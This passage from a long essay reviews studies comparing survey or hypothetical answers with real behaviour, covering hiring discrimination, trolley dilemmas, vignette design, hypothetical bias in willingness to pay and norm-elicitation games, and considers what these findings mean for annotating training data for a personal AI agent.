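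The lack of anonymity is a more serious problem. The researchers had contacted employers at a known work address and could link each response to a company. Forster and Neugebauer reply that people always know when they are taking part in a survey. They do, but they can still be confident that nobody will identify them. Employers whose answers might reveal illegal discrimination have a reason to be cautious whatever their personality. This could also explain why the filter for flattering answers made no difference.

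Pickett adds that the employers had already dealt with one fictitious applicant, who in many cases turned down an invitation or never replied to it. Neither side says which way this would push the survey answers. Forster and Neugebauer could investigate this, because chance determined which employers received the application with a Turkish name.

In *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth reanalysed the public data. They report that the original results fail some robustness checks and that the effects differ between occupational fields. They conclude that surveys remain useful for studying hiring if researchers allow for such differences. Occupations could matter here because electronics firms made up 22% of the field sample but only 13% of the survey sample, though this shift is too small to explain much. Even if electronics firms penalised Turkish names by 20 percentage points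 more than other firms did, their smaller share would reduce the average penalty by less than two points. Small groups also differ by chance. The laboratory group contained 398 real applications, so its estimated name effect has a standard error of about five points.

The objections about the range of attributes and about anonymity still stand, and one study is not enough to support Forster and Neugebauer's claim that factorial surveys "are not suited for studying hiring behavior." But while these objections may explain why the survey failed, they don't improve its predictions. If a few extra attribute values and a traceable email address can remove a seven-point effect, anyone relying on survey answers has to get such details right without knowing which ones matter. Dana's annotators, who read one paragraph about a stranger's calendar, are much further from the real situation than these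 employers were.

### Results from other comparisons

Other studies of hiring have found similar mismatches. In Milwaukee, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent male students with invented CVs, some showing a drug conviction, to apply for 350 jobs in person. Several months later, the same employers answered a telephone survey about how likely they were to hire someone with a drug conviction. Princeton's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* reports the results, published in 2005. More than 60% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire a drug offender, whether the interviewer described him as black or white. Among the applicants whose CVs showed a conviction, 17% of the white men and 5% of the black men got an interview or a job offer.

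The gap between 60% and 17% exaggerates the problem, because an employer can be open to hiring ex-offenders in general and still prefer someone else for a particular job. The difference by race is harder to dismiss, since the survey showed no such difference. Pickett's criticism of this study is that people struggle to remember a description just read to them over the telephone.

Wulff and Villadsen (2019), in *Are Survey Experiments as Valid as Field Experiments in Management Research?*, found discrimination against immigrants in a field experiment on recruitment. They then ran two survey experiments, one of which showed no difference between native and immigrant applicants, while the other showed a preference for immigrants. A researcher who ran only one of these survey experiments would have gotten a clear but wrong answer and could not have detected the error from the data.

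In Krogh's Danish research, by contrast, the field and survey experiments both found discrimination against wheelchair users. In the field, mentioning a wheelchair reduced the share of applications that got a positive response from 17.0% to 7.7%. In a separate survey experiment, employers said they were much less likely to hire an applicant who used a wheelchair. The gap was smaller among employers who reported an accessible workplace and suitable tasks, but it remained significant. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so only the direction of the effect is comparable. Danish law also forbids this kind of discrimination, yet the survey respondents did not hide it. Perhaps they felt able to admit it because they could point to practical obstacles such as stairs, which they could not do when rejecting an applicant with a Turkish name. *Behavioral Validity in Factorial Survey Experiments*,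 published online in 2025, also compares the two methods in studying how employers recruit disadvantaged groups.

Outside hiring, land disputes in rural China show how people can overlook difficulties they have not yet faced. Interviewers described a villager who returns from working elsewhere to find that the village has given his land to someone else. Nearly half of the households said they would petition the government in his place, and more than a third said they would go to court. Among households with a real dispute of this kind, fewer than a third had petitioned and 10% had gone to court. Family connections to officials made people more likely to act in real disputes but not in the invented one, while knowledge of the law had a detectable effect only in the invented one. When people explained why they had done nothing about a real dispute, 27% said the other side was too powerful,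 but only 3% gave that reason for the invented one. Only 208 of the 1,897 households had experienced a land dispute, so the figures for real disputes are rough.

Petzold and Wolbring sort the earlier comparisons by outcome. Survey answers closely matched real behaviour for the Swiss votes, choosing where to live and buying a used car. They failed to match it for keeping found property, hiring ex-offenders and helping clients set up anonymous companies. For behaviour at traffic lights, returning lost letters and ethnic discrimination in student flats, the surveys gave the wrong overall level of the behaviour but roughly the right effects.

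Möller and Petzold's review comes closest to a meta-analysis. They classify 16 validation studies by the strength of the norms and the size of the costs involved, but do not pool the effects. They report that when norms are weak or costs are low, surveys often identify the causes of behavior, even if they overstate how many people will act. Where norms are strong and costs are high, as in discrimination by employers, surveys get both the number and the causes wrong.

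This pattern fits the Turkish names but not every other result. No strong norm protects people who leave college, yet the German survey got that effect wrong. Disability discrimination in Denmark involves both a strong norm and a considerable cost, yet the survey there found the penalty. There are only 16 studies, so a rule that fits most of them could easily fail on the next one.

For Dana's agent, the rule would suggest that surveys exaggerate how often people want to be consulted. "The agent should always ask first" sounds responsible, and a respondent who says so does not have to answer any of the agent's questions.

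### Predicting behaviour and judging what is right

Forster and Neugebauer still recommend factorial surveys for their original purpose, the study of beliefs, attitudes and normative judgments. Their experiments are compatible with this advice but do not test it. The two researchers asked employers whom they would invite to an interview, not whether a Turkish name should count, and interview invitations can't be used to check an employer's opinion about what is fair.

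If the goal is to teach an agent the norm, the absence of a name penalty in the survey looks like a success. The law forbids employers to reject people for their ethnic origin, and the survey answers were consistent with that law. A developer who wanted a fair screening agent would do better to train it on those answers than on the companies' real decisions.

An employer who believes in equal treatment and one who only knows what to say will give the same survey answer. The difference may not matter much for an agent that has to follow a public rule, but it does matter for an agent that works for one person. For example, annotators could all mark Dana's email as unacceptable because they know people aren't supposed to pass on others' medical news, even if most of them would be happy for their own agents to mention an appointment.

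This defence doesn't work for the education result. There is no recognised norm that employers should mark down applicants who tried college and left, and the companies did not detectably do so when they received real applications. An agent trained on the survey answers would regularly mark these applicants down.

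## Moral dilemmas on paper, in virtual reality and with real consequences

The researchers who studied Swiss votes and German hiring could test survey answers only as forecasts, because they never asked respondents what was right. Moral psychologists often do ask, typically about dilemmas in which harming one person spares several. In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man in front of it. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

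Researchers have run moral dilemmas as text, in virtual reality and with real consequences. Some asked respondents what is right, and others asked them what they would do.

### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), 208 students first read ten hypothetical dilemmas in an online questionnaire and rated from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several. One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time, and 192 completed the experiment. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks.

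Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and answered "Would you press the button?" Thirty-four percent said no, whereas only 16% of the students who faced the real cages did not press the button.

The ratings predicted what the second group said they would do. Each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of choosing to press by 2.14. For the students with real cages, the multiplier was 1.35, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1 (no effect). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

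The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because only about 31 students refused to press the real button. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the hypothetical version. The ratings may have predicted real choices as well as they predicted imagined ones, or not at all. The researchers also calculated that the data favoured "no association" by a factor of 5.6, but that figure depends on how large an association they thought possible beforehand, and they allowed for very large ones.

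The ratings did predict how students felt about the real decision. For each extra point of approval, students reported about 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Among students who pressed the button, those with higher approval ratings pressed it sooner. Personality measures such as psychopathy and empathic concern correlated with the ratings but did not detectably predict the real choice.

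Many students also suspected a trick. When students were asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would follow, their average answer was 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain, and most had felt very uncomfortable. Although the results did not depend on how sceptical a student was, the "real" dilemma was partly hypothetical for many of them too.

### Shocks to people

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two later studies, with 794 participants, real shocks and human recipients. Two people working with the researchers would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. This time those answers predicted real choices, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection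 "only very modest" in the essay. The earlier study, with 192 participants, could easily have missed such a weak association.

Bostyn describes the earlier answers as participants' predictions about their own behaviour. But one of the dilemmas he mentions was whether a general should authorise bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten, and few people who answer that question are predicting what they would do themselves.

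After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that knowing a person's first decision did not help the researchers predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds repeating their choice. If, say, 79% redirect the shock each time and the two choices are unrelated, 33% will switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

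A real decision can also be a poor guide to the next one, because it changes the situation. An agent that saw Dana tell Martin about one hospital appointment might not know whether she would mention another, since she may feel that he has heard enough.

The participants' explanations were more varied than the standard theories suggest. Some wanted to minimise harm and some refused to cause it, but others said that the two people sitting together at least had each other, or that fate had decided who sat where. A developer who recorded only the choices would not know which of these norms to teach an agent.

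In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found that hypothetical answers had some value in predicting choices with real consequences. He recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new dilemmas, the tracks held bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley destroyed any bag it hit. The choices of randomly selected participants determined whether others lost real bonuses. People who had always minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. Those who had at least once let the larger number die by doing nothing were more likely to do the same with bonuses. There was weaker evidence that people who had pulled the lever when it spared nobody would do the same with bonuses.

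Dickinson may have found a clearer association than Bostyn partly because his participants each made 15 choices, whereas Bostyn's students made a single choice about the mice. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, calls the evidence on whether dilemma answers predict moral behaviour "rather mixed" and points out that many studies measured the answers and the behaviour only once each, which leaves a lot of random error. But the harm in Dickinson's study was also mild, since a stranger lost only a dollar, and people may find it easy to be consistent when little is at stake.

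### Money against another person's pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants could gain money by letting another person be hurt, whereas nobody gained anything by pressing the button in the mouse experiment. The 20 participants each received £20 and completed 20 trials. On each trial, they could spend up to £1 to weaken a painful shock to the other person, and spending the full £1 prevented it. At the end, the researchers would multiply the remaining money by a random number of up to ten. Participants watched the other person's hand react on what they believed was live video, but the researchers had recorded it earlier.

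A different group of 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep, on average, £1.53 of the £20, while participants in the real version kept £12.52. The researchers had also asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

The difference in format probably exaggerates this gap. In the written version, people had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread match 24 people keeping nothing and two keeping everything, so respondents apparently treated it as one all-or-nothing decision. Participants in the real version could compromise on every trial, and they spent an average of £7.48 on protecting a stranger, which many of them might have considered fairly generous.

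FeldmanHall and colleagues also tested more detailed hypothetical versions. In the most detailed, 15 people met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 trials, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as participants in the real version. The lack of real stakes alone therefore cannot explain why the written answers differed so much from what people did in the real version.

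### Text and virtual reality

Virtual reality also makes a dilemma more vivid without giving it real consequences. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people to read the footbridge dilemma or experience it through a headset. Readers answered "Is it morally acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" People with the headset stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick, while the workers below shouted for help.

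| | Text: acceptable | Text: would do it | Virtual reality: pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and others from a university pool (20 per group) | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| General public (30 per group) | 10% | 10% | 63% |

Switching from text to virtual reality made a far larger difference than changing the wording of the question. But the study was too small to show that the wording doesn't matter, since the difference between 20% and 10% of 20 readers is only two people. *The Neural Basis of Moral Judgement for Self and for Others* notes that earlier research found different answers and different brain activity for the two kinds of question.

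In the headset version, a voice also told participants that they could save the workers by pushing the man, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. The voice added that the choice was theirs, but some people may have taken its urging as an instruction, and the text may not have conveyed this as strongly. A follow-up experiment ruled out the simpler explanation that holding a joystick makes people want to push. Readers who answered text dilemmas with a joystick gave much the same answers as those who used a keyboard.

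*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one study, by Patil and colleagues, the same 40 people answered trolley dilemmas in text and in virtual reality. They chose to sacrifice one person 76% of the time in text and 95% of the time in virtual reality. The gap was larger for people who read the text first. Those who started with virtual reality tended to make the same choice on paper. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* also tested the same people both ways. According to the review, 25% of its sober group endorsed pushing someone in text, and 75% pushed in virtual reality.

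For the footbridge dilemma, the gap ranges from about 12 percentage points to more than 60. For dilemmas about whom a driver should hit, one pair of experiments found almost no difference between text and virtual reality, and participants favoured younger people over older ones in both. Perhaps readers can easily picture a road with two pedestrians but find it harder to believe that a man's body can stop a train, as the footbridge dilemma requires.

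### A poor forecast or a sound report of a norm

These gaps may arise because people are bad at imagining the situation, which makes their hypothetical answers poor forecasts of what they will do. Alternatively, the answers may correctly report a norm that people fail to follow when money, fear or a countdown interferes. The second explanation fits the money experiment best, since few people would defend letting a stranger suffer for a bigger payout. But FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people what they would do, and the answers were wrong as forecasts, whatever norm lay behind them.

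| | Question on paper | Compared with | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and colleagues: ten dilemmas | What is appropriate? | Choice about real mice | Yes |
| Bostyn and colleagues: mouse scenario | What would you do? | Choice about real mice | No |
| Dickinson | What would you do? | Choices about real bonuses | Yes |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | What would you do? | Payments to stop shocks | No |
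| Francis and colleagues | Both | Virtual push | No |

None of these comparisons recorded what people thought was right in the real case, which we would need to know to tell the readings apart. Colman, Gold and Pulford raise this objection to the mouse experiment in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. A student who disapproved of bombing a hideout and then pressed the button did not necessarily act against their own judgment, because they may have thought it was right to redirect a shock between mice.

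The mouse data slightly support the norm reading. Students who had disapproved of sacrificing one to save many felt more doubt and discomfort, as one would expect if they were judging their decision against a standard. But the students' average rating of such sacrifices was 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they had no clear shared norm to break. They also had no obvious selfish motive for pressing the button.

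Judgments of right and wrong can also change when a case becomes real, even for people who only watch. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked 1,215 people about a man who could spare five others from harm by harming one. When the case involved a train, more people said he should act if he was a passenger than if he was a bystander. When it involved a game show with prizes of £200,000, more said he should act if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant. The researchers then staged the game in a laboratory with small sums, so that people judged a decision someone was really making. As in the train case, more people said he should act if he was a participant than if he was an onlooker, but his role no longer affected judgments of whether the act was right.

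This is a problem for anyone who treats paper judgments as a faithful record of people's norms. However, the written game show produced a clear effect only with the £200,000 prizes. The effect with £10 prizes was too weak to be sure of, so the small laboratory stakes may account for some of the change.

A better test would ask the same people about the same case, on paper and again when it is real, and record both what they think is right and what they do. Suppose Dana says on paper that she would never use a friend's illness to excuse her own absence, and then does so when she is late. If she still thinks it was wrong, her paper answer reflected a norm she holds. If she now thinks it was fine because she hadn't pictured how harmless it would be, the paper answer was a poor guide to both her judgment and her behaviour. People also tend to justify what they have done, so researchers should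 ask some participants for their judgment before they act. Colman and colleagues cite an experiment with real meals at stake that measured both judgments and decisions.

### What an agent should follow

People's real behaviour may not be the best training data for an agent, even though the agent acts in real cases, because part of that behaviour comes from pressures the agent does not share, such as a racing heart or having to decide within 20 seconds. One driving study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review found that people chose less consistently under time pressure, and the review treats this as an argument for leaving such decisions to machines. In another, with only 15 participants, people felt more responsible when they drove than when they rode in a self-driving car. They might therefore want a machine to follow a rule that they would not follow themselves.

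The money experiment shows how much the choice of training data could matter. An agent trained on what participants did would spend about £7.50 of its principal's £20 to spare the stranger some of the shocks. An agent trained on the written answers would spend about £18.50. Some principals would be relieved that the second agent had behaved better than they would have, but others would be annoyed that it had spent their money because of generous answers they gave when no money was at stake.

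Researchers could test whether the written answers are a good guide for agents by having participants instruct an agent before the first trial, with real money and a real person receiving the shocks. Participants would have time to think but would still have to pay. If they told the agent to spend nearly everything, the written answers would be a good guide for agents even though they predict people's own behaviour badly. If they told it to keep most of the money, a developer who relied on the written answers would have built an agent that gives away more than its principals want.

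Participants could also revise the instruction after seeing a few shocks. The revised instruction would be based on more information, but it would come from someone who had just lost money or seen another person flinch. If many people changed their minds, the developer would have to decide which instruction the agent should obey.

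## Adding detail and stakes to survey scenarios

In the experiment with money and shocks, a short description produced misleading answers, while a detailed imaginary version produced answers close to what people did with real money. Scenarios for AI agents might therefore need more detail, or annotators might need something to lose. Researchers have tested both ideas, but many of the tests had no real decisions to compare the answers with, so they show that changing the scenario changes the answers but not whether it improves them.

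### More context, smaller effects

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated three well-known political survey experiments, each with more than 4,000 respondents. One asked about a trade deal. In one version the United States gained 1,000 jobs and the other country gained 10, and another version reversed the numbers. Some respondents read little more than this. Others also read either "filler" details, which had no bearing on the choice, or "charged" details, which might change how people react to the numbers. Another experiment asked about a nuclear strike, and because its original scenario was long, some respondents read a shortened one.

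In both experiments, extra context weakened the effect of the main attribute without reversing it. In the trade experiment, charged context shrank the effect significantly, but filler did not. Respondents who read longer scenarios were also worse at remembering the fact the researchers had varied.

Brutger and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to this forgetting. If they are right, extra detail could make training data worse, because an annotator who forgets the word "oncology" cannot take it into account. But an annotator who learns that Martin drove Dana to her first appointment may remember the word and decide that it matters less. In that case, the smaller effect is more accurate. The difference between charged context and filler is weak evidence for this second explanation, since one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that the two kinds of context differ.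 Without real decisions for comparison, the experiments cannot show which version of a scenario produces more accurate judgments.

Brutger and colleagues recommend short scenarios for testing whether an attribute matters at all, and richer ones for measuring how much it matters relative to other factors. An agent needs to know how much an attribute matters, since real messages come with plenty of context.

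In an experiment on immigration policy, some respondents read that the scenario was real and others that it was hypothetical, and the results did not differ. A developer therefore probably gains little by presenting invented scenarios as real. However, the answers had no consequences under either label, so the experiment did not test the effect of real stakes.

Names affected responses only when they belonged to famous people. Calling the target of the nuclear strike Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or "a foreign country" made no detectable difference. But an endorsement from Donald Trump or Joe Biden moved opinions on immigration more than one from an invented politician. By analogy, renaming Martin would change annotators' judgments little, but asking them to imagine one of their own colleagues might change their judgments a lot.

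### Too many attributes and impossible people

Auspurg and colleagues asked 460 students to rate how fair the incomes of invented workers were, from 1 (unjustly low) to 11 (unjustly high). About half the students read descriptions with five attributes, including age, occupation and education. The rest read the same descriptions with seven more attributes, such as job performance, number of children and the employer's finances. With five attributes, a university degree lowered the rating by 1.13 points, so students found the same income less excessive for a graduate. With twelve, a degree lowered the rating by 0.62 points, or 0.83 if the regression controls for the seven added attributes.

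Students' answers were no more erratic for the longer descriptions. The five shared attributes explained 47% of the variation in ratings for the short descriptions and 45% for the long ones, and very few students gave up. Auspurg and colleagues conclude that students coped with the longer descriptions by consistently ignoring some of the attributes. A developer who judges annotators by their consistency would not notice that they had ignored anything.

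A more favourable explanation is that students moved some weight from education to things they considered relevant, such as performance. Five of the seven added attributes did have significant effects of their own, and such a shift would fit Fu and Li's argument that a survey with few attributes exaggerates the importance of each. Again, there was no benchmark to decide between the two explanations.

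Dülmer (2022), in *Vignetten*, repeats a recommendation to use about seven attributes, give or take two, with two or three values each. Auspurg and colleagues call a similar figure a rule of thumb borrowed from cognitive science. Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues point out that many of the earlier studies used students, so the evidence on how much people can handle comes from an unusual group. The students judging incomes rated at most ten workers each. They got faster without becoming less consistent, but this may not hold for an annotator who rates two hundred items in a day.

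Combining attributes at random also produces people who could hardly exist, such as lawyers without a degree. Such cases annoyed people in about 60 interviews before the main study. In the main study, a degree lowered the rating by 1.39 points before a student saw the first person whose education did not fit their job, and by 0.78 points afterwards. Each student saw the cases in a random order, so practice is an unlikely explanation. Auspurg and colleagues suggest that students stopped taking education seriously after seeing an absurd combination.

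The drop was even larger for implausible incomes, such as a hairdresser taking home €15,000 a month. Each extra €100 raised the rating by 0.161 points before the first such case and by 0.055 points afterwards. Much of this drop may come from the answer scale. At 0.161 points per €100, an income of €15,000 would add 24 points, but the scale spans only 10. Once such incomes enter the analysis, the estimated effect has to shrink, even if students pay as much attention to income as before.

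A program that combines attributes at random could produce a scenario in which Dana's agent explains her oncology follow-up to a pizza courier. Annotators would easily reject that, but they might then consider the recipient less carefully in the next item, where it matters whether Martin is a colleague or a client.

*Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) advises researchers to replace unrealistic combinations of values and to ask people like the intended respondents which values occur in practice. It also recommends using video or virtual reality and letting people answer in their usual surroundings. Aguinis and Bradley based this advice on a review of earlier literature and did not test it themselves. Virtual reality changed people's answers to the footbridge dilemma, but nobody knows what those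 people would have done on a real bridge. The Swiss study did have a real-world benchmark, and a plain table showing two applicants side by side matched that benchmark more closely than the format that most resembled the real leaflet.

Aguinis and Bradley also warn that for some high-stakes decisions, such as company mergers, people are unlikely to respond to a hypothetical scenario as they would to the real situation. If so, writing the scenario better will not be enough, and respondents will need a stake in the outcome.

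### How much people overstate what they would pay

Economists have studied the lack of stakes for decades because they often need to value things without a market price, such as a cleaner river. They ask people what they would pay, and people tend to give a higher amount than they pay when the money is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define hypothetical bias as the difference between the two amounts. Many researchers report it as a ratio, so if people say $20 on average and pay $10, the ratio is 2.

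*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, collected 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain hypothetical and real amounts. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35, well below the "factor of two or three" that Murphy and colleagues write is widely believed. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. An Ohio State University press release, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (2018), reports the same factor from Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies.

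A few extreme results may explain part of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that most ratios were modest and a few were very large. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the mean would be 3.03. Someone who saw only the mean could conclude that respondents triple their answers, although four of the five studies found ratios of 1.6 or less.

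### Four remedies and their limits

Penn and Hu report that the bias fell significantly across the studies they collected when researchers warned respondents about it, made the answers consequential, or asked people how certain they were. Both they and Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents chose between options instead of naming an amount. Researchers can also measure the bias and divide it out. All of these remedies come from studies of money, where researchers can compare answers with real payments to see the size and direction of the error.

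Survey designers can add **a warning** before the question that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask respondents to answer as if the money were real. Economists call this "cheap talk". It can correct the average while leaving every answer wrong. Suppose everyone would really pay $10, but half the respondents say $10 and half say $20, for an average of $15. If the warning makes everyone reduce their answer by a third, the answers become $6.67 and $13.33. The average is now correct at $10, but the people who had been accurate are too low and the others are still too high.

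The researcher also has to know the direction of the error before warning against it. Answers about payments are usually too high, but annotators judging Dana's email might be too lenient about the vague reason and too strict about the specific one. A developer who warned them against leniency would then make the second error worse.

**Consequences.** A researcher can tell respondents that their answers may influence a real decision, such as whether a town introduces a charge to clean up its river. This works only if respondents believe it, and they can be hard to convince. Even the students standing in front of real cages of mice thought, on average, there was a 55% chance that no shock would follow. Influence can also give people a reason to exaggerate. For example, someone who wants a clean river and expects others to pay for it benefits from naming a high figure.

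Developers can truthfully tell annotators that their labels will train an agent and so influence what happens to people like Dana. But the annotators still suffer none of the harm if her news gets out.

Researchers can ask respondents who say they would pay how sure they are, and count only the confident ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes, 40 of them are at least 8 out of 10 sure, and 25 are completely sure. If the researcher knows that 40 people really pay, the right cut-off is 8. Without that knowledge, the estimate could be 60, 40 or 25, depending on which cut-off the researcher prefers.

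Dividing every answer by the measured ratio is a simple correction, but the ratio from one setting may not suit another. According to the Ohio State release, Hu, one of the two researchers behind the 131-study analysis, would like to build an app that predicts the bias from the type of study, the participants, and whether the good is public or private. The correction can be rough, as in the Mannheim experiment with misdirected emails. Dividing the survey figure of 66.5% by 1.35 gives 49%, and dividing it by 2 gives 33%, while the real figure was 37.9%.

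A correction factor also leaves the relative sizes of the attribute effects unchanged. The German employers penalised a Turkish name by 7 points in real applications but by only 0.1 points in the survey. Matching the real penalty would require multiplying the survey effects by 70, which would also raise the 5-point penalty for leaving college to an implausible 350 points.

### Paying people to predict what others find appropriate

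Willingness to pay is a preference that a real purchase can test, but a purchase can't test whether an action is appropriate. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) instead gave people a financial stake in their judgments of appropriateness by paying them to match each other's answers.

Their raters read about a person who can share money with a stranger, a situation that economists call a dictator game. They rated each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, the researchers picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. A rater who thought that keeping all the money was fine, but expected the others to condemn it, had a better chance of the bonus by condemning it too. The bonus therefore rewarded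 raters for reporting the norm, meaning the judgment they expected others to share, rather than their own opinion.

The 199 raters saw one of two versions of the game. In the standard version, the person starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the person decides how much to give. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the person can give money or take it. The possible final amounts are the same. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and averaged them:

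| Final split (person, stranger) | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | give nothing | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | leave it as it is | 0.93 |

When giving $2 produced an $8 and $2 split, 35% of raters called it very inappropriate, 51% somewhat inappropriate, 10% somewhat appropriate and 4% very appropriate, for an average rating of about −0.44. When taking $3 produced the same split, 55% called it very inappropriate.

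The same can happen with disclosures. Martin may learn about Dana's follow-up appointment because her agent volunteered it, or because he asked why she was away and the agent answered truthfully. A scenario that states only the result, "Martin knows about the appointment", hides a difference that people may care about.

### How well the ratings predicted behaviour

Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would split the money equally in the bully version, because every way of keeping more than half was rated worse there. They then had 106 other students each play one of the two versions with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version.

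The ratings alone would have been a poor forecast. Over 80% of raters called an equal split very appropriate in either version, yet most players kept more than half. To predict choices, Krupka and Weber combined the norm with self-interest:

attractiveness = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × rating

The two weights, estimated from the students' choices, are 0.656 for each dollar kept and 1.858 for appropriateness. In the standard version, an equal split scores 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90, and keeping $8 scores 4.43. In the bully version, the scores are 5.01 and 4.00. The statistical model sets the odds of one choice over another at *e* raised to the difference in their scores. The equal split is therefore 1.6 times as likely as keeping $8 in the standard version and 2.7 times as likely in the bully version. The weights also imply that a student would give up about $5.66 to do something very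 appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

A formula usually describes the choices it was fitted to fairly well, so applying the same weights to other researchers' experiments was a harder test. In one of these experiments, people could leave the game with $10 without the stranger ever learning that there had been anything to share. Raters scored this exit at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for staying and keeping the $10. Most players took the exit, and sharing fell by about half. The formula predicted the direction of this change. It also predicted the main changes in an experiment with $5 at stake, but overestimated the amount of fair behaviour. Krupka and Weber accept that much higher stakes would probably need different weights.

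The raters' judgments therefore helped predict how behaviour would change between situations, even though most people did not do what the raters called most appropriate.

### Do the raters have to be involved?

An annotator has no part in Dana's situation, so it matters whether people who are involved see the norm differently. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) used the matching method with people who decided how to share money, people who received it, and people with no part in the game. The three groups reported much the same norms.

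This result is encouraging for developers who want annotators to report a norm on behalf of others, but it is weaker evidence about people's own preferences. The method pays people for matching others' answers, which encourages them to set their own interests aside. A recipient who privately felt entitled to half the money had no reason to say so. Sharing $10 with a stranger is also simpler than deciding what a colleague should know about an illness.

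Matching can also reward a shared mistake. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators privately think that Dana's agent may mention "a medical appointment", but nearly all of them expect the others to object. They will mark the message as inappropriate and collect the bonus. Their answers accurately describe what people believe the norm is, but an agent trained on them would withhold something most people are happy to share. Krupka and Weber acknowledge that raters could coordinate on something other than a norm, but they cite another study in which foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match Americans than when they had to match people from their home country, in line with known differences between the countries. This suggests that raters draw on real knowledge of norms, but not that people privately endorse those norms.

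*Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, by Görges and Nosenzo, also defines norms as shared understandings. Under that definition, it makes sense to measure what people expect others to say.

Krupka and Weber paid all their raters, so their study cannot show the effect of payment. To measure this, a developer could randomly assign annotators to three groups. The first would give their own opinions, the second would predict the most common answer without a bonus, and the third would predict it with a bonus. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of changing the question, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the money.

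### What a bonus can buy

A bonus can make annotators read more carefully. A developer can mix in scenarios with an obvious answer, such as one in which an agent posts Dana's medical records on a public website, and pay a bonus to annotators who reject them. This should reduce the blanket approval that distorted the Swiss survey. It would not have corrected the answers of employers who read carefully but misjudged what they would do.

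The developer has no correct answer to reward for the message about Dana's follow-up. If the question is what people generally consider appropriate, the developer can reward the most common answer instead, but this risks rewarding a shared mistake. The most common answer doesn't show what Dana herself wants, because it only reflects other people's guesses.

The developer can still give Dana a stake by acting on her answer. If she approves the message, her agent sends it to Martin, and if she refuses, he gets an email that doesn't include a reason. This gives her good reason to think about what she wants. But even if she approves the message, the developer learns only what she chose, not whether it was appropriate to tell Martin.

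## What people say about privacy and what they disclose

Researchers have argued for two decades over how much a choice like Dana's reveals. In surveys, most people say they value privacy highly, yet they give personal details to shops and websites for a small discount or for nothing. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. An agent would give out Dana's date of birth for a coupon if it were trained on her shopping habits, but not if it were trained on the survey answers.

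### The evidence for a gap

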